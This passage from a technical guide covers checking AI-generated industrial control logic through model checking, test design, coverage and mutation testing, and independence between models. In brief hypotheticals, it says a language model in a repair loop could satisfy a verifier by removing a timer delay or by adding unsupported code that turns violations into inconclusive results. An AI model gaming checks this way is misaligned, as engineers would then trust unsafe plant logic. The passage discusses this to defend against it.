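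Properties contain mistakes too. PLC engineers audited the 117 tasks, which came from Agents4PLC, in three rounds and found defects in the checking criteria of 43. After further review, Tu and colleagues had revised 53 tasks. The problems included wrong constants, thresholds that the requirements did not support, and tautologies, which are true of any program. Some properties contradicted each other, so no program could satisfy them all, and a repair loop would keep changing code that was already correct.

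### Searching every sequence of scans

A model checker treats the PLC program as an endless loop. In each scan it allows the inputs to have any value of their type, runs the program once and checks the property. A simplified interlock for a motor that can run in two directions shows how this works:

```
Forward := ForwardButton AND NOT Reverse;
Reverse := ReverseButton AND NOT Forward;
```

The property is that `Forward` and `Reverse` are never both on at the end of a scan. A bounded search makes, say, 20 copies of these two lines, one per scan, and uses a solver to look for button presses that violate the property in any of them. The solver finds none, but at 100 milliseconds per scan this covers only the first two seconds of operation.

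To cover all later scans, the verifier can use k-induction, which has two parts:

- **Base case:** the property holds in the first k scans after the program starts.
- **Inductive step:** whenever the property holds for k scans in a row, it also holds in the next one.

If both are true, the property always holds. For the interlock, k = 1 is enough because if the first line turns `Forward` on, the second line turns `Reverse` off in the same scan, whatever happened before.

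*ESBMC-PLC* reports that a 20-scan search could not determine whether a textbook interlock of this kind was safe, but k-induction proved that it was. The test suite had labelled it unsafe because an earlier translation used each output's value from the previous scan, so in the translated program, pressing both buttons at once would turn on both directions. The researchers corrected the label after a check that did not use their translation also proved the program safe.

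The inductive step can fail even when a property is true. Suppose a program copies a sensor reading through two redundant channels, and all the variables start as false:

```
A2 := A1;  A1 := Sensor;
B2 := B1;  B1 := Sensor;
```

`A2` and `B2` are always equal. But with k = 1, the step may start from a state in which `A1` is true and the other three variables are false. The property holds in that state but fails one scan later. This state can never occur, like the counters at 50 and 20 in the alarm comparison. With k = 2, the proof succeeds because `A1` and `B1` contain the same reading after one scan.

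ESBMC, the model checker behind ESBMC-PLC, uses a stricter version of the inductive step, which its developers introduced to fix a wrong verdict. This version can prove only properties that a single scan preserves from any starting state. In tests with longer channels and with pairs of counters, ESBMC-PLC found every planted fault, including one that took 47 scans to appear, but could not prove any of the correct programs. PLCverif proved them all using NuSMV, a model checker that calculates which states the program can reach.

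Timers make the search harder. With a fixed scan of 10 milliseconds, a bounded search took 32 seconds to show that a program met a 2-second deadline in every run of up to 201 scans. When a scan could last anywhere from 10 to 30 milliseconds, the search reached only 9 scans before timing out at 300 seconds. The researchers then gave the verifier extra facts, such as that a timer's elapsed time never exceeds its preset. With these, k-induction proved exact deadlines for single timers set to as long as 20 seconds, each in under 0.2 seconds. The verifier checks each supplied fact before using it, so a mistaken one cannot lead to a false proof.

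The choice of tool also depends on the programming language. PLCverif reads Siemens' dialect of Structured Text, and ESBMC-PLC mainly reads ladder diagrams. An earlier *ESBMC-PLC* paper claims "strictly stronger verification guarantees" than PLCverif's. It also reports that, on programs with timers, ESBMC-PLC's proofs are 400 to 2,000 times faster than those of nuXmv, one of the model checkers PLCverif uses. The later tests with channels and counters show that the first claim does not always hold, so an engineer may need both tools.

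ESBMC-PLC rejects programs that contain anything it cannot translate exactly. It accepted only 28 percent of 413 ladder programs from public GitHub projects. On a suite of 241 labelled programs, it gave no wrong verdicts when judged against the corrected labels, but its developers had written 217 of those programs.

### Reading the counterexample and repairing the code

A counterexample shows that the code violates the property, but not which of the two is wrong. *ESBMC-PLC* gives the example of a stairwell light that a motion sensor turns on for 20 seconds and that people can also switch on with a button. An engineer might first write the property "if the light is on, either the sensor detects motion or the button has switched the light on".

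The verifier finds a violation that takes two scans to occur. In the first, the sensor detects someone and the light comes on. In the second, the sensor no longer detects anyone, but the timer keeps the light on. This is what a stairwell light should do, so the engineer has to correct the property, for example by limiting how long the light may stay on after the last motion. A language model told to repair the code could have satisfied the original property by removing the delay.

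The program also had a real error. When someone presses the button, one instruction switches the light's manual setting on and another switches it off in the same scan, so the button never turns on the light. The original property did not cover this error, but the verifier issued a warning that both instructions could run in one scan.

A counterexample can also come from an input that the equipment cannot produce or from an error in the translation. Someone should identify the cause before the language model changes the code.

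### The six planted defects

Suppose a language model had written the transformer diagnosis directly from the standard's text. An engineer could write properties based on the standard and on decisions about the cases it leaves open. The counterexamples below give the ratios in the usual order:

| Defect | Property that reveals it | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong boundary | A sample with three defined ratios never gives "internal fault" | 0.02, 2, 3 |
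| "Normal" by default | A sample with a suspected fault never gives "normal" | 0.05, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Exchanged conclusions | "Partial discharge" requires a methane/hydrogen ratio below 0.1 | 0.05, 2, 0.5 |
| Contradictory condition | An acetylene/ethylene ratio of at least 3 always gives arc discharge, with or without overheating | 5, 0.5, 2 |
| Missing acetylene reading | A sample without an acetylene reading never gets a diagnosis | Undefined, 2, 4 |
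| Misread threshold | An acetylene/ethylene ratio of at least 0.1 never gives overheating alone | 0.5, 0.5, 4 |

This result makes the method look better than it is, because it is easy to choose the right properties when the defects are known. An engineer who had not thought to write the third property would have missed the exchanged conclusions. An equivalence check finds them even if no one anticipated the error.

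The last property finds the misread threshold only if its author takes the value 0.1 from the standard itself.

### Properties that hold for the wrong reason

The property "the workflow reports arc discharge only if the acetylene/ethylene ratio is at least 3" holds in the copy with the contradictory condition, but only because that copy never reports arc discharge. Such a proof is vacuous because the property can't be violated if its trigger never occurs.

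To detect this, the engineer asks the model checker to prove that the workflow never reports arc discharge. The desired result is a counterexample, which shows that the trigger can occur. If the model checker proves the statement instead, the original proof was vacuous. ESBMC-PLC runs this check automatically. In its test suite, 2 of 207 properties were vacuous. One concerned a fault signal that never came on, and the other a second pump that never ran.

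A property can also miss the fault even when its trigger occurs. *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) uses two public collections that pair legitimate PLC programs with malicious versions. Many of the programs control tanks, so the obvious property to check concerned the valves, but every malicious version left the valve logic unchanged and added a loop that never ends once a sensor has a certain value. All of them would have satisfied the valve property, but they violate the property that every scan finishes.

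An engineer can estimate how much a set of properties misses by planting faults in the program. In *K-ESBMC*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) made 60 small changes to two programs, such as swapping a timer's type or removing a condition. Forty of the changes altered the program's behaviour, but the existing properties caught only 11 of those. They then wrote 15 programs with properties designed to test particular instructions, and these still caught only 32 of 73 changes that altered behaviour.

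### Undecided properties

Tu and colleagues count a program as a "verified pass" if PLCverif confirms at least 80 percent of its properties. The 117 tasks have 607 properties, or about five each, so a typical program can pass with one property violated. The 80 percent threshold may be useful for comparing code generators, but the violated property could be the one that prevents two valves from opening together, so a release decision should require proof of every safety property.

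A verifier may also fail to decide whether a property holds, meaning that it neither proves the property nor finds a violation. The researchers measured how often this happened in a separate set of 1,293 programs written by SemaPLC.

| Programs | Number | Properties | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without real numbers or timers | 916 | 4,653 | 75.7% |
| With real numbers | 345 | 1,845 | 87.0% |
| With timers | 32 | 174 | 0% |

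Most failures in the timer programs occurred because the verifier did not support the code or could not translate it. This limit is specific to the setup, since PLCverif decided the properties of ten timer programs in the *ESBMC-PLC* tests. In those tests, a script had converted the code to Siemens' dialect, and Siemens' library supplied the timers.

An inconclusive result must never count as a pass. If a release script accepted everything except a proven violation, all 174 timer properties would pass without the verifier having decided any of them. In a repair loop, accepting inconclusive results would reward the language model for writing code that the verifier cannot analyze, because the model could turn a violation into an inconclusive result by adding an unsupported timer. Tu and colleagues count undecided properties as unsatisfied, which is safer but means that SemaPLC's 72.6 percent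 pass rate partly reflects the verifier's limits.

ESBMC-PLC distinguishes four verdicts: safe, violation, unknown and refused. A bounded search that finds no violation counts as unknown because it has not covered scans beyond the bound.

Giving the verifier more time may not help. The developers also ran ESBMC on C code that MATIEC, an open-source PLC compiler, had generated from their test programs. With a limit of two minutes per program, this route proved only 2 of the 128 programs that ESBMC-PLC had proved safe and left 125 undecided. Raising the limit to 15 minutes settled none of the 125. The verifier's search included states in which a flag in MATIEC's code had frozen an output, although nothing in the programs sets that flag. After the developers ruled out those states and added a few similar facts about counters, the verifier proved 117 of the 125.

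If a property remains undecided, the engineer can try another verifier or split the property into simpler ones. Running the program can give some evidence about timers, but only for the situations tested. The release record should still list the property as unproven.

### Errors in the verifier

A mistake in translating the program for the verifier can produce a false proof, as it can in an equivalence check. To look for such mistakes, Dantas and colleagues built K-ESBMC, a formal description of ladder diagrams that can also run them scan by scan. They first compared its timers and counters with the code in OpenPLC, an open-source PLC system, and found errors in K-ESBMC itself, including timers that fired one scan too early.

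They then used the corrected version to check an older ESBMC-PLC on 13 programs. The two agreed on 10. All three disagreements came from how ESBMC-PLC translated timers:

- **A false proof:** ESBMC-PLC ignored the stairwell light's timer and declared the original property safe, although the timer violates it. The verifier did warn that it had not modelled the timer, but still reported success.
- **False alarms:** In two versions of a traffic light controller, ESBMC-PLC let the timers' outputs have any value. It then reported that both directions could have a green light at once, which the real timers prevent.

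The newer ESBMC-PLC models these timers and finds the stairwell violation. For a given program, it can also compare its translation with MATIEC's C code, but only over a single scan, so the comparison can miss errors that depend on a timer's earlier state. Both K-ESBMC and the newer tool use MATIEC's timers as their reference, so neither would reveal a mistake in those timers. The newer tool is also known to silently drop jump instructions in some ladder diagrams.

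Engineers should therefore read a verifier's warnings as well as its result, and check that it detects a violation they have deliberately introduced. For important properties, they can run a second verifier that shares as little code as possible with the first.

### Differences between the model and the hardware

A correct translation can still lead to a false proof if the verifier assumes different hardware from the device that will run the program. *ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) gives the example of a tank alarm that must sound at 80 percent. To calculate a percentage, the program first multiplies the sensor reading, which ranges from 0 to 1,023, by 100.

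With 32-bit integers, the verifier proves that the alarm always sounds. But an Arduino Uno uses 16-bit integers, which cannot exceed 32,767. At a reading of 898, the tank is about 88 percent full and the multiplication should give 89,800. On the Uno, the result wraps around to 24,264, so the program calculates a level of 23 percent and the alarm does not sound.

The researchers also checked 123 public programs for such overflows, using 16-bit integers but no limits on the inputs. The verifier reported violations in 54 programs, all of them false alarms that depended on readings the board's sensor inputs cannot produce, such as −32,764. After the researchers limited the inputs to between 0 and 1,023, the false alarms disappeared, but the verifier could not decide whether those 54 programs were safe. In total, it proved 32 programs safe and left 91 undecided.

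The input limits can also be wrong. The researchers assumed that every integer input came from a sensor with readings up to 1,023. A value that arrives over a network may be larger, so the limit could hide a real overflow. They have not run any of the programs on physical boards, so they have not confirmed that the tank alarm fails at a reading of 898.

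## Synthetic test cases, expected results and coverage

A test case pairs an input, such as five gas readings, with an expected result, the answer the logic should give. The case is synthetic if someone made up the input instead of taking it from a real sample. The engineer runs test cases on the installed workflow or controller, which avoids the differences between a verifier's model and the real device, but the cases cover only the inputs someone thought to try.

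A test set can miss a defect because no input triggers it, or because the expected result contains the same mistake as the logic.

### Choosing the inputs

The smallest useful set has one case for each result in the source model. For the transformer workflow, this means eleven cases: the nine diagnoses, "refer to an expert" and "no diagnosis". The last two are easy to leave out. In the Fault2Flow demonstration, Wang and colleagues generated test data for each type of fault. A set built only on fault types would omit codes 0-0-0 and 0-1-1, so it wouldn't catch the planted branch that returns "normal" for those codes.

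Eleven cases still leave most of the table untested. Arc discharge has six code combinations, and a single case covers only one. The three ratios have only 27 combinations in total, so the engineer can test them all.

Larger logic may have too many combinations to test them all. A common compromise is pairwise testing, in which every pair of values from any two inputs occurs together in at least one case. For the three codes, nine cases are enough: 0-0-0, 0-1-1, 0-2-2, 1-0-1, 1-1-2, 1-2-0, 2-0-2, 2-1-0 and 2-2-1. But this set would miss the exchanged conclusions, which are at 0-1-0 and 0-2-0. Pairwise testing reliably finds errors that depend on two inputs, but a diagnosis here can depend on three.

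Testing every code combination with typical values doesn't test the thresholds. For each threshold, the engineer adds a value just below it, one exactly at it and one just above it. With thresholds at 0.1, 1 and 3, this gives nine values per ratio:

```
0.09  0.10  0.11     0.99  1.00  1.01     2.99  3.00  3.01
```

Three ratios then need 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 cases. The equivalence check needed fewer values per ratio because the engineer had read the thresholds in both pieces of logic. A test set has to work even if nobody knows what thresholds the language model wrote. For example, if the workflow used a threshold of 2.9 instead of 3, a case with a ratio of 2 would pass, but one with a ratio of 2.99 would fail.

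The test cases should contain gas readings rather than precomputed ratios, so that they also test the workflow's division. Whole-number readings are safest for cases exactly at a threshold. In JavaScript, 30 divided by 300 equals 0.1, but fractional readings can introduce a rounding error unrelated to the threshold.

The last set contains missing or invalid readings. If each of the five gas readings can be positive, zero or missing, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The engineer should add a few negative numbers, some text in a number field, and a value with a decimal comma. JavaScript's `parseFloat` stops reading at the comma, so it turns "0,5" into 0.

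| Test set | Cases | Planted defects it finds |
|---|---|---|
| One case per result | 11 | "Normal" by default, exchanged conclusions, contradictory condition, and the missing reading if acetylene is the gas left out |
| All code combinations | 27 | "Normal" by default, exchanged conclusions, contradictory condition |
| Values around each threshold | 729 | The same three, and the wrong boundary |
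| Zero and missing readings | 243 | Missing acetylene reading |

The wrong boundary is harder to catch than it appears from the table. Of the 729 cases, 81 have an ethylene/ethane ratio of exactly 3, but only nine of those are certain to fail. In the other 72, the acetylene ratio already indicates a discharge and the diagnosis doesn't depend on ethane, so the workflow may give the right answer even though it has no code for the third ratio.

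The misread threshold is not in the table because finding it depends on where the expected results come from.

### Expected results from a language model

Suppose a language model reads the standard's 0.1 as 1.0, then writes both the workflow and a test for it:

```
Workflow:         IF acetylene/ethylene < 1.0 THEN code := 0
Test input:       ratios 0.5, 0.5 and 4
Expected result:  overheating above 700 °C
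```

The workflow returns "overheating above 700 °C" and the test passes, although the sample indicates a low-energy discharge under the standard. More tests from the same model would not help, since the model would use the same wrong threshold to calculate each expected result.

Fault2Flow's repair loop relies on synthetic test cases, so a wrong expected result could lead it to replace correct logic with faulty logic and then report success.

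*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives an idea of how often model-written tests are wrong in general programming. Four models wrote test suites from a specification alone, and the researchers ran the suites on a correct human-written program and on wrong programs for the same request.

| Model | Suites that passed the correct program | Suites that failed wrong programs | Repositories with wrong programs |
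|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |

A good suite would score close to 100 percent in both percentage columns. GLM-5.2's suites failed most of the wrong programs, but more than half of the suites also failed the correct one. The results for wrong programs come from few repositories, and Fable 5's true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 29 percent. A single wrong expected result may be enough to make a suite fail a correct program, so the share of individual expected results that are wrong is probably much lower. Still, an engineer who gets a failure from such a suite can't assume that the program is at fault.

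Tests are less useful when the model sees the code before writing them, because the model tends to record what the code does instead of what it should do. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which tests written from faulty code detected about 14 percent of faults, down from 25 percent. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) gave models only the written requirements and found that the expected results agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program. A model that writes tests for the transformer workflow should therefore work from the standard without seeing the workflow.

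A person still has to write a correct specification, according to *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), which also bases tests on a specification. Reading the model's expected results is not a reliable substitute for writing one, as the title of *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) indicates. In its example, a test has to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The generated check skips pairs with equal values when it should only avoid comparing a number with itself, so it misses two identical numbers. A programmer could easily accept this line of code because it looks reasonable.

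When a test case fails, someone has to find the cause before changing anything. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) sorts failures of generated tests into four groups. The test may require something the specification doesn't, the specification may omit the behaviour or be ambiguous, the specification may contradict the intended behaviour, or the test may not have run properly. The benchmark assumes the program is correct, so for control logic the engineer needs a fifth group for errors in the logic itself. A dispute about codes 0-0-0 would fall in the second group, because the specification doesn't cover them, and the engineer would settle it in the source model.

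### Asking a second model

Having one model write the workflow and another write the expected results helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Suppose each misreads 5 percent of the rules. If their errors were independent, both would misread 0.25 percent of the rules. If the second model also misread half of the rules the first misread, both would misread 2.5 percent, ten times as many.

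In the 1980s, some engineers proposed testing safety-critical software by having two teams of human programmers write the same program and running both versions on large numbers of inputs. Outputs that agreed would count as correct, so nobody would have to work out expected results. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption behind this proposal, that separately written programs fail independently.

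Researchers gave students at two universities the specification of a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students, working separately, wrote 27 programs. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

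Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures had been independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the 1,255. The students had not copied one another, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

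About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives a different answer in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people got them wrong in the same way. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

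*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. It used the same specification and 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, 48 of which produced a program that passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs had the same geometric error. To decide whether three points fit inside a given circle, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. This error occurred in all three languages and with several companies' models.

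Taking the majority answer from three programs still cut the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. But the worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs.

Other kinds of task show similar overlaps. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied programs that twelve models wrote for 224 contest problems. They compared the number of failures each pair of programs shared with the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail 5 of 20 tests, for example, chance predicts 5 × 5 / 20 = 1.25 shared failures. On ordinary tests, 65.9 percent of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance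 predicts, and on edge cases 71.8 percent did. Edge cases include the largest and smallest permitted values, so a second model may be a weak check on thresholds.

Some of this overlap is because certain tests are harder for everyone, and many of the twelve models were small or old. But using a newer model may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or base architecture.

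Reading a legal text is more like reading a technical standard than programming is. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. One attractive wrong option can produce much of this agreement, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for how tempting each question's wrong answers are. The cause of the agreement matters little for testing, because a tempting misreading of a standard would mislead both the model that writes the control logic and the model that writes the expected results.

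If an engineer uses a second model, it should come from another developer. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the model had some effect on which tests failed, while changing the prompt had almost none. The second model also shouldn't see the first one's code, explanations or tests, since *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that it could inherit a misreading from any of them. Disagreement between the two models about an expected result is then worth investigating, but agreement doesn't show that the result is right.

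### Expected results from other sources

A script can run the frozen source model on each input and record the output as the expected result, which is the only practical way to get expected results for hundreds of cases. Tests against these results can find errors introduced when the language model turned the source model into a workflow, including the wrong boundary and the exchanged conclusions. They can't find the misread threshold because the source model contains the same error.

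If somebody instead wrote a script directly from the standard, using its threshold of 0.1, then 243 of the 729 boundary cases would fail. Those are the cases with an acetylene/ethylene ratio of 0.10, 0.11 or 0.99. Writing this second script takes little time because the method is small.

An expert can also work out the answers by hand for a smaller set of about twenty cases, which would cover the eleven results, the important thresholds and some missing readings. The expert should write down each answer before seeing the workflow's. At least one case should have an acetylene/ethylene ratio between 0.1 and 1, where the misread threshold changes the code.

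Recorded faults are the only source of expected results that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the standard. If a utility opened a transformer and found burn marks from arcing, the expected result is arc discharge, even if the standard's tables give a different diagnosis. But there are few such cases, and most involve faults serious enough for someone to open the transformer. They also test the three-ratio method together with the workflow, so a mismatch doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

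A reasonable combination is to run the source model to get expected results for the large test sets, have an expert work them out from the standard for a small set, and add any recorded faults. Language models can suggest unusual inputs for all of these sets without supplying the expected results.

### Branch, path and condition coverage

Engineers often judge a test set by its coverage, which measures how much of the logic the tests execute. Different kinds of coverage demand different numbers of cases. Suppose a pump may run only if a tank has enough water and either an operator or an automatic controller asks for it:

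```
IF Water AND (Operator OR Automatic) THEN
    Pump := TRUE;
ELSE
    Pump := FALSE;
END_IF;
```

Branch coverage is the share of branches that the tests execute. Two cases are enough for 100 percent here, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. Both cases would still pass if the language model had written OR instead of AND, or vice versa.

Path coverage is the share of a stated set of paths that the tests execute. This program has only two paths, so the same two cases cover them. Adding a separate IF statement for an alarm after the existing one would create four paths, although two cases could still cover all the branches.

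Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. For each condition, there must be two cases that differ only in that condition and have different outcomes. The pump needs four cases:

| Case | Water | Operator | Automatic | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | On |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Off |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Off |
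| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | On |

Comparing cases 1 and 2 shows the effect of the water, cases 1 and 3 that of the operator, and cases 3 and 4 that of the automatic controller. The pump would run in case 3 if the AND were changed to OR, and would stay off in case 1 if the OR were changed to AND. Testing every combination of the three conditions would take eight cases. With ten conditions it would take 1,024, but eleven are often enough for MC/DC. The aviation standard DO-178B requires MC/DC for the most critical aircraft software.

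Tests that achieve full MC/DC can still miss errors. If "enough water" means a level of at least 20, tests at levels of 10 and 50 satisfy the criterion but can't distinguish "≥20" from ">20". Coverage also measures only the code that exists. The copy of the transformer workflow that mishandles a missing acetylene reading has no branch for that case, so tests can cover every branch without trying it. In the copy with the wrong boundary, the 27 typical cases execute every branch except the internal-fault branch, which the engineer expects to be unreachable.

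### Whether coverage predicts fault finding

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested whether coverage indicates how well a test suite detects faults. They drew 31,000 random suites, each with 3 to 3,000 tests, from the existing tests of five large Java programs. They measured three kinds of coverage for each suite, then planted small faults in the programs and counted how many the suite detected.

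Test suites with higher coverage detected more faults, with correlations of about 0.8 to 0.95. But larger suites usually have higher coverage too, and among suites of the same size, the correlation fell for every program. It fell from at least 0.8 to almost zero for Joda Time, but remained between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than counting executed statements.

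Their conclusion drew objections. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) compared suites from many projects, as a developer with only one suite might want to, and found that statement coverage was the best predictor of detected faults. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including Holmes, who co-wrote the original study, argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020) that researchers shouldn't hold suite size constant at all. Developers add tests to cover more code, so comparing random suites of equal size removes part of the benefit that coverage has in practice.

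The studies agree that a suite can't detect a fault in code it never executes, but differ on how much high coverage adds. They provide little evidence about small control programs with complete coverage, since the random Java suites rarely reached very high coverage. An engineer can therefore use low coverage as a sign that cases are missing, but shouldn't accept a test set just because its coverage is 100 percent.

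The risk is greater when software generates tests to reach a coverage target. *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (Gay, Staats and colleagues) notes that this is tempting in fields such as avionics, where standards require coverage and tools can produce the inputs automatically. A tool that only needs to execute a branch may generate an input for which the branch doesn't affect the result. In the transformer workflow, it could test the ethane threshold with a sample that has a high acetylene ratio. The test would execute the faulty comparison but still produce the right diagnosis.

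### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures whether a test set notices faults, not just whether it executes code. Software makes many copies of the logic, each with one small change, such as ">" for "≥" or AND for OR. It runs the tests on every copy, called a mutant. If at least one test fails, the set has killed the mutant. The mutation score is the share killed:

```
mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)
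```

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test can kill it.

The ratio table, for example, compares three ratios with three thresholds each, which gives nine comparisons. Each mutant changes one comparison so that a ratio exactly at the threshold falls into the lower range. Three of these mutants are equivalent to the original because the code is the same on both sides of the threshold. An acetylene/ethylene ratio, for instance, has code 1 both just below and just above 1. A test could kill the other six mutants.

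The 27 cases with typical values kill none of the six mutants, even though they cover nearly every branch. The 729 boundary cases kill all six. If an engineer had only the 27 cases, each surviving mutant would show which case to add, such as a sample with an ethylene/ethane ratio of exactly 3.

Someone has to decide whether each surviving mutant is equivalent, meaning that it behaves the same as the original logic. Inozemtseva and Holmes avoided this work by treating every mutant that a program's full test suite missed as equivalent. That was up to 35 percent of mutants, and probably included some that revealed real gaps in the tests. For control logic without memory, the solver from the equivalence check can determine whether a mutant is equivalent, and any counterexample it returns can be used as a test case.

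Mutants are useful only if tests that kill them also find real faults. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined this using 357 real faults from five Java programs. According to Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, that study found a moderate to strong correlation between killing mutants and detecting real faults, stronger than the correlation between statement coverage and detecting real faults. A later study by Papadakis and colleagues found only a weak correlation among suites of equal size, so the dispute about suite size also applies to mutation scores.

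A high mutation score doesn't show that the expected results are right. If the source model contains a misread threshold, tests derived from that model can kill every mutant of the faulty workflow while the workflow itself passes. Mutation changes only existing logic, so it is also unlikely to reveal that the workflow lacks a branch for missing readings.

### What a run of passes shows about the failure rate

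People are often tempted to turn test results into a failure rate. Suppose the logic fails on a share p of all inputs. If the engineer draws n inputs at random, the chance that every one of them passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with n passes at 95 percent confidence, the engineer sets this chance to 5 percent:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

With n = 16, this gives the limit of about 17 percent for the 16 Fault2Flow cases. Solving for n shows how many cases a stricter claim needs:

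| Failure rate to rule out | Random cases needed, all passing |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a program fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs takes about 3,000 test cases with no failures, or roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. If one case fails, the requirement rises to about 4,740 cases. The worst program in Knight and Leveson's experiment passed its 200 acceptance tests but failed on nearly 1 percent of the million inputs it was later given. A program with that failure rate has about a 14 percent chance of passing 200 tests.

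For equipment whose failure could kill people, such testing soon becomes impractical. Ruling out a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on a single machine. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no statistical method can establish reliability at this level. They argue that using several separately written programs does not solve the problem, because no experiment can show that the programs fail independently.

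All of these figures assume that the test cases are a random sample of the inputs the logic will receive in service. Synthetic cases almost never are, because the engineer chooses them to expose defects. An ethylene/ethane ratio of exactly 3 occurs in 11 percent of the boundary cases, but in only 0.06 percent of all possible pairs of readings with two significant figures. The boundary set contains no missing readings. If a laboratory omitted acetylene from 5 percent of its reports, a workflow could pass all 729 cases and still mishandle one real sample in twenty.

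Samples generated by a language model have the same problem, because nothing ties them to a particular utility's mix of transformers, laboratories and faults. A failure rate for the transformer workflow would have to come from a random selection of that utility's own past samples, with expected results that an expert has determined independently. For logic with memory, each case would have to be a whole sequence of readings, such as a complete start-up, because thousands of scans from one uneventful afternoon provide very little independent evidence.

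The sample must also consist of cases that were not used to develop the logic. If a language model regenerates the workflow until it passes a set of cases, those passes show only that the workflow met the loop's stopping condition. The engineer needs to keep some cases out of the loop and run them once on the final version. If one fails and someone corrects the workflow, the engineer adds that case to the ordinary test set and needs a fresh sample for a new estimate.

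## Running the logic against a simulated plant and then real equipment

A test case's inputs are fixed in advance, but in operation the logic's outputs move equipment, and the equipment's response determines the next input. Engineers reproduce this first in a closed-loop simulation, where the outputs change a simulated plant whose sensors feed the logic, and then on real hardware. Some errors appear only in these tests because they depend on how the platform handles data, what the program has stored, how the signals are connected or how long the equipment takes to respond.

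### Errors that appear only in execution

Workflow software can change a value as it passes from one program to another. Suppose a laboratory reports 30 microlitres per litre of acetylene and 0 of ethylene. JavaScript calculates the acetylene/ethylene ratio as infinity, which passes the test "at least 3". But if the workflow sends the ratio to another program as JSON before testing it, JavaScript writes `null`, because JSON is a text format that cannot represent infinity. If the receiving program also uses JavaScript, it treats `null` as 0 in the comparison, so the ratio counts as below 0.1.

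The codes are then 0-2-0, and the workflow reports overheating at 150–300 °C. The source model requires "no diagnosis" here, and the acetylene reading is six times the level at which the standard calls for attention. Testing each program separately could miss this error, so the engineer has to enter the zero in an actual laboratory report and follow it to the final result.

The same program can also behave differently on different PLC platforms. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,205 generated programs on two PLC runtimes under identical conditions. The recordings differed in 18 of 5,570 pairs of runs. In 13 of these, one runtime converted times in milliseconds and the other in seconds. In the other five, one runtime detected an integer overflow, while the other let the value wrap around. None of the differences changed whether a program completed its task or broke a safety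 rule, but the comparison covered only programs that both platforms accepted, and one platform's compiler had rejected 979 of the 2,200 programs. Engineers should therefore run the final tests on the controller model the plant will use.

Errors in retained state can disappear before a test ends. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, give the example of a shift register, a row of four bits that moves each bit along one place and takes in a new one at the front. The reference program starts at the back, while a program written by GPT-4o starts at the front:

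```
Reference        Generated
Q3 := Q2;        Q0 := D0;
Q2 := Q1;        Q1 := Q0;
Q1 := Q0;        Q2 := Q1;
Q0 := D0;        Q3 := Q2;
```

If all four bits are 1 and the new bit is 0, the result should be 0111. The generated program gives 0000, because each line copies a value that the line above has just changed. Two scans later, a reset sets every bit to 0 in both programs, so a test that compared only the final outputs would miss the error.

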